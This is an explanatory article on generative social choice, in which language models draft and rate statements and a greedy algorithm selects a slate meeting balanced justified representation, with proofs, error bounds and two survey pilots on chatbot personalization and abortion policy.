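# Generative social choice: language models and proportional representation of opinions

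## The problem, the framework and the standard of fair representation

Generative social choice is a method for turning many people's free-text opinions into a short list of statements that represents them in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 100 people answer an open question, such as how society should deal with abortion, in their own words, and five statements must represent them all. If 60 people hold broadly the same view, about three of the five statements should express it. A view shared by 20 people should get its own statement, even if the other 80 dislike it. A language model writes candidate statements and predicts how fully each one would capture each person's view. An algorithm from voting theory then selects the final list.

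*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The seven authors posted the preprint in September 2023, presented the work at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2024, and revised the preprint in March 2025. The final version appeared in the Journal of the ACM in 2026 (volume 73, issue 2, DOI 10.1145/3799709), according to co-author Ariel Procaccia's publication list, *Working Papers*.

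### Why an ordinary vote does not fit

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. It usually starts from a short, fixed list of alternatives that everyone has ranked or approved, but an open question comes with no such list. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which British voters could choose either the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. No intermediate arrangement was on the ballot, so none could win, no matter how many people might have preferred one.

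One remedy is to let participants write the alternatives. On Polis and Remesh, two platforms for online consultation, people submit comments and then agree or disagree with the comments of others. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, observed that picking a handful of comments from such votes is the same problem as electing a committee, with comments as the candidates and agreements as approval votes. Seen this way, the obvious rule of keeping the most popular comments has a plain defect. If 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, every comment on the list comes from the first set. (Polis has a second procedure, based on clusters of like-minded participants, to soften this, but it carries no formal guarantee.)

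Missing votes are the other difficulty. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on 10.57 of them, roughly 5%. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the platform fixes in advance which comments each person will see, the number of voters needed for a fair selection can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of comments. If the platform instead chooses what to show based on earlier votes, the number of voters needed for a slate of fixed size grows only slightly faster than the number of comments.

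Even a perfect version of this process can return only statements that somebody wrote, and the statement that twenty people would most fully endorse may be one that none of them wrote. Fish and colleagues therefore count every well-formed, on-topic statement as a candidate. This makes the list of candidates practically endless, and most of them have no votes. A language model helps with both problems because it can write statements that nobody proposed and estimate, from what a participant wrote, how that participant would rate a text they have never seen.

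The statements on a slate may contradict one another. Systems such as the Habermas Machine instead look for a text that people with differing views can jointly endorse. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine alongside generative social choice.

### Proof first, measurement second

Social choice theory relies on proofs, but nobody can prove much about the output of a large language model. Fish and colleagues therefore split the design of a process into two parts. First, they assume that the model answers certain precisely defined queries perfectly, and they prove what an algorithm built on those queries guarantees. Then they drop the assumption and measure how well a real model answers the same queries. The proofs show which queries are worth testing, and the test results show whether a proof can sensibly rely on them.

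The authors argue that this makes the theory future-proof, because the theorems stay the same while models get better at meeting their assumption. That seems right, but for now the guarantee depends on that assumption holding. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) notes that the guarantee fails when the answers are not optimal, and proves weaker guarantees for answers that are only roughly correct. A proof that assumes optimal answers shows that the algorithm introduces no unfairness of its own, but whether a particular slate is fair to particular people is still an empirical question.

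### The two queries

The formal model has a set N of n participants, a universe U of possible statements and a slate size k. Each participant i has a utility uᵢ(α) for each statement α, which measures how fully α captures their view. In the abortion pilot, this was a rating from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The algorithm starts with only N and k, and can access U and the utilities only through two kinds of query.

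The discriminative query DISC(i, α) returns uᵢ(α), the utility of one participant for one statement. The generative query takes a group S and a whole number r:

GEN(S, r) is the statement α in U that maximizes the r-th highest value among {uᵢ(α) : i in S}.

The number r controls how widely the statement must appeal. Suppose S has five members and only two statements are available. Statement A would get ratings of 6, 6, 1, 0 and 0, and statement B would get 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. GEN(S, 2) returns A, because A's second-highest rating is 6 and B's is 4. GEN(S, 5) returns B, because B's lowest rating is 3 and A's is 0. At r = 1, the query produces a statement that fits one person as closely as possible, whatever the others think of it. When r equals the size of the group, the query maximises the rating of the least satisfied member, which tends to favour broad common ground over detail.

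The useful setting lies between these. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should serve twenty people, so r is 20. An exact answer to GEN(N, 20) is the statement with the highest possible minimum rating within some group of twenty participants. The query does not specify who the twenty are, so answering it well involves finding both a group that can agree and a statement that expresses their agreement.

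### What justified representation misses

The fairness standard comes from committee elections, in which each of n voters approves any number of candidates and a rule elects k of them. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) reasoned that a group of n/k voters is large enough to claim one seat. Their standard, justified representation (JR), requires that whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a member of the committee. They showed that a committee satisfying JR exists for every set of ballots, but that several prominent voting rules can fail to select one. The most-popular-comments rule can fail JR because it can leave the 49% without representation.

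JR is a low bar, however. Once a person approves of a single statement on the slate, JR gives that person no further claim. Fish and colleagues illustrate the trouble with three participants and a slate of three statements:

| | α | α′ | β | β′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slate {α, β, β′} satisfies JR because everybody approves of something on it. Yet two-thirds of the participants get only one of the three statements, and the remaining third gets the other two. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, describe the same problem in a slate of seven, where two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy JR and anything can fill the other five places. This is a serious fault in a document meant to inform a decision. Boehmer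 and colleagues imagine nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite, summed up by two statements of equal length. JR permits that slate, but a reader would think opinion was evenly divided.

### Balanced justified representation

The remedy of Fish and colleagues is to limit how many people one statement may stand for. A slate W satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR) if some function ω from N to W assigns every participant to a statement, with either ⌊n/k⌋ or ⌈n/k⌉ participants on each (n/k, rounded down or up), such that no coalition S of participants, statement α in U and threshold θ together meet all three of these conditions:

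- |S| ≥ n/k
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

In the running example, each of the five statements represents twenty people. The slate fails if, however the people are divided among the statements in groups of twenty, some twenty people would all rate the same statement, written or unwritten, at 5 or higher and their own assigned statements below 5. The same test applies at every other rating level.

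In the table above, n/k is 1, so each statement is assigned exactly one participant. The slate {α, β, β′} fails because participant 1 or participant 2 must be assigned a β statement worth 0 to them, and that person alone is a large enough coalition to object in favour of α. The slate {α, α′, β} passes. A slate with α twice and β once also passes, because the definition allows repetition, and repeating a statement shows how common the view is.

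BJR implies JR. If a coalition has a claim under JR, none of its members approves of anything on the slate, so no assignment can satisfy them.

### One statement per person

An older and better-known way to strengthen JR would also have dealt with the first table. Extended justified representation (EJR), which Aziz and colleagues proposed in the same paper, lets a group's claim grow with its size: if ℓ · n/k voters agree on ℓ candidates, at least one of them must approve ℓ members of the committee. Participants 1 and 2 could thus claim two statements. Later work extended EJR from approvals to numerical utilities by adding up what a person gets from every item on the slate. Fish and colleagues object to the adding up, and their second table, with two participants and two statements to choose, shows why:

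| | α₁ | α₂ | β | β′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The slate {α₁, α₂} gives each participant one statement that fits closely and one that is worthless to them, for a total of 3. The slate {β, β′} gives each of them two vaguer statements, for a total of 4, so EJR rules out {α₁, α₂}. Only {α₁, α₂} satisfies BJR, because a participant assigned to β or β′ could object that α₁ or α₂ would have suited them better.

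BJR defines representation by matching each person to one statement, so the rest of the slate does not count towards representing them. *Generative Social Choice* traces the idea to the political scientist Burt Monroe, who in 1995 proposed dividing voters into equal-sized groups with one representative each. This approach suits a slate meant to show readers what people think, because one text that captures a view precisely tells them more than two that half capture it. It is less suitable for a person whose opinion has several separate strands that no short text can cover.

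Boehmer and colleagues respond to that worry by noting that large groups still control several statements. They add that their version of BJR, which limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, implies a form of EJR if any two statements can be joined into one that is no longer than the two combined and has at least their combined utility. This is because a group with a complaint under EJR could join the statements it wants into one, which would give it a complaint under BJR.

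The proviso would reverse the verdict in the second table, though, because β and β′ joined would be worth 4 to both participants and would beat the specific statements. Ratings of how well a text captures a view also do not add up in this way. If they did, two statements that each score 4 on the scale from 0 to 6 would score 8 when joined, which is more than the scale allows.

There is also some practical evidence against using EJR here. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Fish and colleagues used plain approvals and tested one algorithm for JR and another for EJR. The EJR algorithm tended to produce slates full of near-identical statements, even though the prompt told the model to avoid repetition. BJR also allows near-copies, so Hafid and colleagues added a separate diversity requirement when they applied it to comments by US participants on the right to protest. On the more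 divisive questions, their approximate versions of JR and BJR left far fewer people without a statement they approved of than selecting comments by number of approvals did, especially when the slate was very small. At moderate sizes, a rule that spread its choices across the range of opinion sometimes did better. Most of the votes in that dataset were statistical estimates, but the findings held on a second dataset with complete votes.

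Apart from JR, BJR neither implies nor is implied by the other standards in this family, even when utilities are only 0 or 1. Fish and colleagues prove this with two small cases. In one, a slate of four statements represents six participants, so a fair share is 1.5 people. Three participants agree on two statements, which entitles them to two places under EJR. The slate fails EJR because it has only one statement that any of them likes. It satisfies BJR because two of the three like that statement, which leaves only one person dissatisfied, fewer than the fair share of 1.5.

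The other case has eight participants and a slate of four statements. Half the participants like α, half like β, and the other two statements please one person each. The slate satisfies core stability, a very demanding standard under which no group can use its share of the places to make all its members better off. It fails BJR because two people must be assigned to each statement, so some will be assigned to one they do not like even though they like another on the slate. Listing α and β twice each would satisfy BJR.

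Without the common threshold θ, a coalition could object whenever each of its members prefers α to their assigned statement. This rule would be simpler and stricter, but some sets of opinions would then have no acceptable slate. For example, six participants might form two trios, with three statements to choose. In the first trio, participant 1 rates α at 2 and γ at 1, participant 2 rates β at 2 and α at 1, and participant 3 rates γ at 2 and β at 1. The second trio has the same pattern of ratings for three other statements, and neither trio values the other's statements. At least one trio must then get at most one of its own statements. If the first trio gets only α, participants 2 and 3 would both prefer β, and two people are enough to object. Whichever statement the trio gets, some pair could object in the same way.

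With the threshold, that complaint no longer counts. Participant 3 rates β at only 1, so θ can be at most 1, and participant 2 already has a statement rated 1. BJR thus excludes some objections even when everyone who makes them would benefit from the change. It also assumes that a given rating means about the same thing for different people. But some slate always satisfies BJR, and given perfect answers to the two queries, a simple greedy process that adds one statement at a time always finds one.

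## How the algorithm picks statements, and what it guarantees

Each round of the greedy process finds a statement that serves one fair share of the participants as well as possible, then sets those participants aside so that the next round can concentrate on everyone else. With 100 participants and five statements, a round has three steps:

1. A generative query, GEN(S, 20), produces the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the participants still waiting (S). The process adds it to the slate.
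2. Discriminative queries supply every waiting participant's rating of this statement.
3. The process assigns the statement to the 20 participants who rate it highest and removes them from S.

After five rounds, everyone has been assigned to a group. The algorithm uses five generative queries and at most 300 discriminative ones, because the rounds start with 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 people. When the participants do not divide evenly, group sizes differ by one. For example, 102 participants would form two groups of 21, then three of 20.

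Fish and colleagues adapted their greedy process from Greedy Approval Voting, a rule for committee elections that Aziz and colleagues studied. It elects the candidate with the most approvals, removes every voter who approves of that candidate, and repeats with the remaining voters. In a variant, each round removes at most n/k voters (rounded up), so the other supporters of a very popular candidate can still help elect further candidates. The greedy process works like this variant, but it uses ratings instead of approvals and treats every possible statement as a candidate. Only the order of the ratings matters, so the process would choose the same slate if the top rating were 10 instead of 6.

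### A worked example

Suppose six participants need a slate of two statements, so each statement stands for three people. Only three statements are possible:

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Statement B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Statement C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the first round, the third-highest rating is 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so the process picks A and sets aside participants 1, 2 and 3. Among the other three participants, the third-highest rating is 0 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so the process picks B. Everyone gets a statement they rate 5 or 6.

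The slate {A, C} breaks BJR, even though C has the highest average rating (4, against 3.5 for A and about 3.7 for B) and nobody dislikes it. Three people are enough to claim a statement, and participants 4, 5 and 6 all rate B at 5 or higher. Under {A, C}, each of them gets a statement they rate below 5, because they rate A at 2 or lower and C at 4. The slate {B, C} fails in the same way, because participants 1, 2 and 3 all rate A at 6.

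### Why the process always satisfies BJR

A group of at least n/k participants who all rate some statement α at θ or higher has a valid complaint only if every member rates their assigned statement below θ. The process eventually sets everyone aside, so some member of the group is the first to go. At the start of that round, the whole group is still waiting, so at least n/k waiting people rate α at θ or higher. The generative query returns the statement with the highest rating level that n/k waiting people all meet, so that statement does at least as well as α. Everyone set aside in that round, including the first member of the group, therefore rates the chosen statement at θ or higher, and the group has no valid complaint.

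This argument covers every group, every rating level and every statement, including ones nobody has written. But the guarantee protects only people who agree with enough others. The last round groups together whoever is left, and if those people have little in common, even the best statement for them may get poor ratings. BJR allows these poor ratings unless a large enough group of dissatisfied people could agree on something better.

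### How many people one query must cover

A generative query about 100 participants needs a prompt that describes all 100. Fish and colleagues note that each description can easily take hundreds of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), while GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used, accepts 128,000 in total. Models may also make poor use of a very long prompt. A national consultation could exceed even a larger limit. Fish and colleagues therefore asked whether a process could guarantee BJR with queries that each cover only some participants.

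With n participants and a slate of k statements, no process can guarantee even the weaker JR standard if each query covers (n/k)(1 − 1/k) people or fewer, however many queries it makes. For 100 participants and five statements, this limit is 16 people. To prove this, suppose there is one popular statement that all 100 people like and, for every possible set of 16 people, an unpopular statement that only those 16 like. A query about any 16 people can return their unpopular statement, because they like it as much as the popular one. A slate of five such statements pleases at most 80 people. At least 20 people then like nothing on the slate, and because they all like the popular statement, the slate fails JR. Fish and colleagues call this effect overshadowing, since every query can return an unpopular statement instead of the popular one.

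In principle, queries about groups of n/k people, a full fair share, are enough. A process can query every group of that size and keep the best answer, but 100 people can form about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20.

The problem remains with somewhat larger queries. Fish and colleagues prove that with queries about n/8 people, any process needs at least (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) queries to guarantee BJR. For a slate of five, this result adds nothing, because n/8 is below the earlier limit. For a slate of ten, n/8 is more than a fair share, and the minimum is about 830 queries for 1,000 participants and about 3 × 10³⁵ for 10,000.

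This second proof also relies on overshadowing, but it has to use chance, because a process might happen to query the right group in any fixed set of opinions. Each participant is therefore given a random colour. With 1,000 participants and ten statements, there are five colours, and each colour has a popular statement that its roughly 200 members like. Every set of 50 people also has unpopular statements that only they like. A query covering 125 people includes about 25 of each colour, so an unpopular statement with 50 supporters beats the popular ones. A popular statement can win only if the query includes more than 50 people of one colour, which has a chance of at most about 1 in 4,000 for each colour. A process that makes too few queries may therefore return only unpopular statements. Ten of them please at most 500 people, and at least 100 of the remaining 500 or more must share a colour.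 Those 100 people are a fair share, and one popular statement would have satisfied them all.

### Random samples as a way out

Fish and colleagues call the opinions in these proofs contrived. The proofs require that almost any group, however mixed, has a statement that its members like and nobody else does. Real opinions presumably have more structure, and the researchers measure this structure with the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory.

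The VC dimension is the largest d for which there is a set of d possible participants where every subset can be separated from the rest by some statement. A statement separates a subset if everyone in it rates the statement at or above some level θ and everyone else in the set rates it below θ. If opinions lie on a line from left to right and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 2, because with three people, no statement can appeal to the two at the ends but not to the one in the middle. For positions in a three-dimensional space, it is 4. Even without such geometry, a limit on statement length keeps the VC dimension finite. For 50-word statements in English, a crude upper bound is about 1,000.

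When the VC dimension is finite, a modified greedy process can put its generative queries to random samples. For a slate of five, each round works like this:

- The process draws a random sample of all participants and drops anyone whom an earlier round has set aside.
- A generative query finds the statement with the highest rating at a rank equal to 19% of the sample's original size.
- Discriminative queries go to everyone still waiting, and the process sets aside the 18% of all participants who rate the statement highest.

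The percentages are slightly below 20% to allow for sampling error. If the sample is large enough, a statement's support in the sample differs from its support among all the waiting participants by at most one percentage point, for every statement and every rating level at once. A group of 20% of the participants makes up at least 19% of the sample, so the query cannot miss a statement they all like. A statement with 19% support in the sample also has at least 18% support overall. After five rounds, about 10% of the participants remain. They are too few to form a group with a valid complaint, and the process can divide them among the five statements.

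The necessary sample size depends on the number of statements k, the VC dimension d and the accepted probability of failure p, but not on the number of participants. Fish and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to a national audience with a model that reads only a limited amount of text. Their appendix gives the sample size as 16·C·k⁴(d + log(k/p)), where C is an unspecified constant. For five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, this is about 194,000 times C. Accepting a 5% chance of failure still requires about 86,000 times C, and doubling the number of statements multiplies the sample size by more than 16.

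The process samples only when there are more than twice as many participants as the formula requires. Otherwise, it queries everyone. The inequalities in the proof also need C to be at least 32, which raises the first figure to more than six million people. A sharper proof might need far fewer people, and a sample of a few hundred might work well in practice, but this theorem does not show that it would. It proves that the sample size eventually stops growing, but at a size far too large for any current prompt.

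A later paper, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026), avoids this kind of generative query. It studies chatbots that consult simulated individuals before answering a contentious question. Each of the original queries takes many calls to a language model, which is too slow while a user waits, so the paper's method selects from answers that the simulated individuals give. The paper proves an approximate form of proportional representation from a random sample whose size grows only with the logarithm of the population. The proof assumes that a numerical description of each person and each answer determines how much the person likes the answer.

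In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) also consider the original queries much harder to implement than their own, which draw a random statement from a fixed source such as a language model. They look for a single statement that no group can veto. Roughly speaking, a group of 30% of the voters can veto a statement if they all prefer more than 70% (plus a tolerance ε) of the source's output to it. About 1/ε² queries are enough to find an acceptable statement with high probability, and no algorithm can always succeed with substantially fewer. The method does not produce a slate that represents opposing views.

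### Statements that cost words

Boehmer and colleagues changed the greedy process by replacing the fixed number of statements with a word budget and allowing for wrong answers to the queries. With 80 participants and 160 words, each participant controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs 10 supporters. The word-budget version of BJR assigns 10 people to that statement. It doesn't allow any group to control enough words for another statement that all its members rate at θ or higher if they all rate their assigned statements below θ.

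The original generative query fixes the number of people and looks for the statement with the highest rating. The new query fixes a rating level and a maximum length, and looks for the statement that the most people rate at that level or higher. The algorithm begins at the top level and tries different lengths. Whenever a statement has at least the number of supporters its length requires, the algorithm adds it and sets aside that number of them. When no statement qualifies, the algorithm moves down one level. The number of statements therefore depends on the opinions, and nobody has to choose it in advance.

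### When the answers are wrong

Four numbers describe how far the queries may be off:

- **β** is the largest error in any predicted utility, in either direction.
- **γ** is the share of the best statement's supporters that the returned statement is sure to have. At γ = 0.8, a query that could have found a statement with 50 supporters returns one with at least 40.
- **δ** is the amount by which the utility of those supporters may fall short of the requested level.
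- **μ** covers length. At μ = 0.9, a query with a 20-word limit only has to match the best statement of up to 18 words. Boehmer and colleagues added this term because GPT-4o often wrote less than the limit allowed.

When answers are exact, β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1. Otherwise, the algorithm has a proven guarantee of (2β + δ, 1/(γμ)). The first number is the shortfall in utility that the guarantee allows, and the second is how many times the normal size a group must be before it has a claim.

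Suppose β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9 in the example with 80 people. The factor is 1/0.72, or about 1.39, so a group needs 14 members instead of 10 to claim a 20-word statement. The tolerated shortfall is 3, so if 14 people would all rate some 20-word statement at 6, at least one of them is guaranteed to be assigned a statement they would rate at 3 or higher. On a scale that starts at 1, this guarantees nothing for a statement that the group would rate at 4 or lower, because no rating can be more than three points below 4.

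The error β counts twice because the algorithm can misjudge statements in two ways. It may underrate a good statement by β and pass over it until the required level has dropped by that much. It may then overrate another statement by β and assign it to someone who likes it less than predicted.

A quick version of the algorithm requests statements only for the current level. This is enough when the predicted utilities are exact and the generative query errs only in the number of supporters, but it can fail badly when the predictions are wrong. For example, it might obtain a statement that many people rate at 5, predict a rating of only 4 for each of them, and reject it. The same can happen at each lower level until everyone has a statement they rate at 1. The version with the full guarantee also requests statements for every higher level, so the rejected statement can come up again once a predicted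 rating of 4 is enough. With 80 people, 160 words and six levels, this raises the maximum number of combinations of level and length to try from 480 to 3,360.

Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the guaranteed utility shortfall of 2β + δ, even if all statements have the same length and the aim is only JR. This is because a statement worth 1 to someone and a statement worth 2β + 1 can both have a predicted utility of β + 1, so the algorithm cannot tell them apart. The generative query may also have missed a statement worth δ more.

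The result for group size is slightly less tight. For a slate of m statements, no algorithm can guarantee a factor as low as (1/μ) · m/(mγ + 1). With eight statements and the error levels above, this bound is 1.20, while the algorithm achieves 1.39. The gap narrows as the number of statements grows. If all statements have the same length and γ and μ are known, a modified algorithm closes it.

These are worst cases, and simulations gave better results. The simulations used 100 artificial populations of 60 people with random opinions on five issues, which made it possible to calculate exact answers and then add errors. With exact answers, neither version ever violated the word-budget form of BJR. With β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, the full version violated it in 45 populations and the quick version in 65, though the violations were much smaller than the theorem allows. With errors of β = δ =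 2 and γ = μ = 0.7, the full version violated it in all 100. Even moderate errors can therefore produce a slate that violates BJR but comes fairly close to satisfying it.

In the theorem, β must bound the prediction error for every participant and every possible statement, including statements that were not in the trial. An average error from a trial, such as the 0.93 points that Fish and colleagues measured on their scale from 0 to 6, is therefore not a valid β. A single prediction that is wrong by three points makes β at least 3. The tolerated shortfall is then at least 6, the whole length of the scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

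The average may also be too optimistic for the selected statements, because the algorithm favours high predicted ratings and so tends to pick statements that the model overrates. The value of γ is even harder to establish, since measuring it would require knowing the best statement anyone could have written.

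## How language models answer the queries, and the two pilots with people

To run the greedy process, Fish and colleagues turned both queries into prompts for GPT-4o. They tested the result on a survey of 100 US residents about abortion policy. The participants answered several open questions at length and summed up their view in a statement. They also rated five example statements from 0 to 6 and explained each rating.

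### Predicting a rating

In the discriminative query, GPT-4o predicts how one participant would rate a new statement. The prompt contains the participant's written answers, then the example statements with that person's ratings and explanations, and finally the new statement without a rating. The past ratings help because they show how generously the person uses the scale.

Since the answer is a single digit, the query can use the probability of every digit instead of only the most likely one. If the model gives a probability of 20% to a rating of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5, the query returns the weighted average, 4.1. Fractional ratings prevent many ties when the process chooses which 20 people to set aside.

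Fish and colleagues tested the query by hiding one of a participant's five ratings at a time and predicting it from everything else. The 500 predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. Because the process uses only the order of the ratings, the researchers also compared predictions in pairs. When the two true ratings differed, the predictions were in the right order 86.7% of the time, counting tied predictions as half right. Predicting the same rating every time would have scored 50%. The order was rarely wrong when the true ratings were more than one step apart.

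The query also ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly when both ratings were for the same statement. Recognising which statements are popular doesn't help with these pairs, though it could be enough for a model to do well on the test as a whole. The process makes this kind of comparison whenever it looks for the 20 people who like a statement most, and about one in six would be wrong.

The real task may be harder than the test, because the process often has to choose between statements that differ only in emphasis, while the five example statements took distinct positions. The ratings of the two most strongly pro-choice examples also had a correlation of 0.88, so a person's rating of one was a good predictor of their rating of the other.

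### Writing a statement for a group

Fish and colleagues first tried to answer the generative query with a single prompt that described all the participants and specified how many of them the statement should serve. They used GPT-4 in 2023, and its output changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the participants. Statements for large groups were bland, probably because the model wrote them to satisfy everyone. The output also changed little when the researchers requested a statement that suited a few people very well instead of one that suited many people moderately well.

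GPT-4o had the same trouble with the number of people. When the researchers split the task in two, the model was poor at finding people who could agree but good at writing a statement for a group that someone had already picked. They therefore left the grouping to a clustering algorithm:

1. GPT-4o condenses each participant's answers into bullet points and a short overview. The ratings are left out so that the example statements do not influence the new ones.
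2. The program draws 50 bullet points at random from all the summaries, and GPT-4o rates how far each participant agrees with each point. Every participant then has 50 numbers, and people with similar views have similar numbers.
3. The program forms groups of like-minded people in two ways. One starts from a single participant and adds the closest others, and the other divides the participants into clusters of equal size.
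4. GPT-4o writes a consensus statement for each group.
5. Discriminative queries predict how everyone still waiting would rate each statement. If the statement has to serve 20 people, the program keeps the one with the highest 20th-best predicted rating.

Statements not selected in one round stay available for later rounds. In the abortion pilot, the process generated its anti-abortion statement in the first round but selected it only in a later round.

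A test of the 2023 version shows why several sources of statements are useful. In each of 50 runs, the researchers drew 40 participants and looked for a statement that would serve 20 of them. They wrote one statement from the opinions of all 40, one from five random people, one from six like-minded people and one from a single person. The statement from the six like-minded people was the most reliable but was the best of the four in only about a third of the runs. The experiment's 8,000 predicted ratings cost about $500, which kept the researchers from trying larger groups.

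The writing step of the GPT-4o version was tested on groups of four participants. The success rate was 61.1% with one generated statement and 79.0% with the best of four. All these results use predicted ratings, because the participants never saw the new statements. Part of the improvement is automatic, since the best of four candidates cannot have a lower predicted rating than any one of them. The participants' real ratings might have improved less if they had seen the statements.

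### Chatbot personalization, November 2023

The first pilot, which OpenAI funded through a grant program, was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents recruited through the online platform Prolific. The sample was balanced by age, gender and race. The participants read some background, considered three scenarios and answered four open questions. They also rated six example statements on a five-level scale.

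The process used GPT-4 to produce five statements from these answers. Each contained a rule for chatbots, a short justification and an example. Four were about privacy or control of data, and one was about truthfulness.

A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to best fit the ratings. Of the 100 people, 75 said their assigned statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

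The other seven had varied reasons. Four did not trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all available data outweighed the risks. At least three doubted that chatbots could tell what is true. Even if all seven had agreed, they would have been far short of the 20 needed to claim a statement.

Each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement to the other four. Fish and colleagues took this as a sign that the statements expressed different opinions. But people were assigned to statements using the same ratings, so some preference would have appeared even if the statements had differed very little. The pilot also provides little evidence about whether the method can represent people who firmly oppose one another, because so much of the slate was about data and privacy.

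### Abortion policy, August 2024

Abortion is a better subject for that, and the 2025 revision of the paper replaced the chatbot pilot with one on abortion from August 2024. The new pilot again used one sample to generate the slate and another to rate it. For each survey, Fish and colleagues recruited 110 US residents through Prolific and removed answers that looked careless or machine-written, including one that contained a notice that the user had reached the free limit for GPT-4o. They then chose 100 people to match the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote, though the samples were younger than the country as a whole.

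Three of the five statements on the slate say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as a form of birth control but accepts it when the mother's life is in danger or, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest. It also calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

This division roughly matches the views of the people whose answers produced it. About 60 of them gave their highest rating to one of the two most strongly pro-choice example statements, 17 preferred to restrict abortion to certain circumstances, and 15 wanted it to be illegal. Another eight favoured legal abortion in the first trimester and restrictions afterwards. No statement on the slate expresses that position, but a group would need 20 people to be entitled to one.

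For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote five statements from a single prompt. The second sample rated all ten statements. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

| Result among 100 people | Slate from the process | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Rated it "exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
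| Rated it "excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Rated it below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint (20 would break BJR) | 5 | 9 |
| Most people who preferred one statement from the other slate | 6 | 12 |

The process did better on every measure, but its advantage was small. 84 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, compared with 78 for the single prompt, and the average ratings differed by only 0.16 points. The pilot also compared just one slate from each method, on one topic. Abortion may be an unusually easy topic for the single prompt, because Americans have written so much about it that a model can produce the main positions without a survey. The process might have a larger advantage on a local question that few people have discussed online, but this pilot didn't test that.

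The averages are high partly because the researchers chose the most favourable assignment of people to statements. Across all ten statements and all participants, the average rating was only 2.74. Choosing that assignment is legitimate, since BJR requires only that some suitable assignment exists, and both slates had the same advantage. But the 5.31 average measures how much people liked the statement assigned to them, not the slate as a whole.

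The three pro-choice statements are nearly identical, and each group of participants rated all three about the same. The repetition is consistent with BJR, but it leaves less room for differences within the majority. The single prompt produced a more varied slate, with two strongly pro-choice statements, one for a time limit, one for a ban with exceptions and one for a complete ban. But that variety left a larger group with a complaint, nine people who rated one of the process's pro-choice statements at 6 and the statement assigned to them from the single prompt's slate lower. The largest such group for the process's slate was five people who favoured a complete ban.

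Neither group comes close to 20, so the test found no violation of BJR in either slate. But it checked only the five statements on the rival slate, whereas BJR covers every statement anyone could write. GPT-4o wrote both slates, so both might have missed the same opinion. Fish and colleagues therefore say the test cannot establish whether the slate satisfies BJR.

### Can a model predict what one person thinks?

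Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that language models are poor at predicting how people will judge new statements, especially on the contested topics where generative social choice would be most useful.

Flechtner's main evidence comes from 1,980 simulations in which five AI agents answered survey questions on a subject from a real citizens' assembly. In two-thirds of the simulations, the agents also discussed the subject. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents argued politely and gave reasons, but their initial opinions were about a third as varied as the human participants'. When he gave agents different viewpoints based on real survey answers, their opinions became more varied than the humans'.

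He also cites Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), who compared 54 models with 526 people who had taken part in deliberations. They measured whether those who agreed about the arguments also agreed about what to do. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, people averaged 0.34 and models 0.18.

These findings are a serious problem for replacing a citizens' assembly with AI agents, but they bear much less on the discriminative query. In the simulations, models gave their own opinions or played a general viewpoint, and in the comparison they answered without any information about the individuals. None of the models had to predict a particular person's rating from that person's explanation. The abortion survey tested this on a highly contested topic, and the model correctly ordered 83.3% of pairs of ratings for the same statement.

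Other studies have tried to predict opinions from demographic facts. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) asked three leading models to answer as members of groups defined by characteristics such as age, education, income and race, and compared the results with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Using the survey average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers. Depending on the topic, the models made the groups too similar or too different.

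In the abortion test, a model given only the average opinion would predict the same rating of a statement for everyone, so it would score 50% on pairs that concern the same statement. GPT-4o did much better when given each person's written answers and four of their ratings. The test does not separate the effect of the text from that of the ratings, so it does not show how well GPT-4o would do in consultations that collect only comments.

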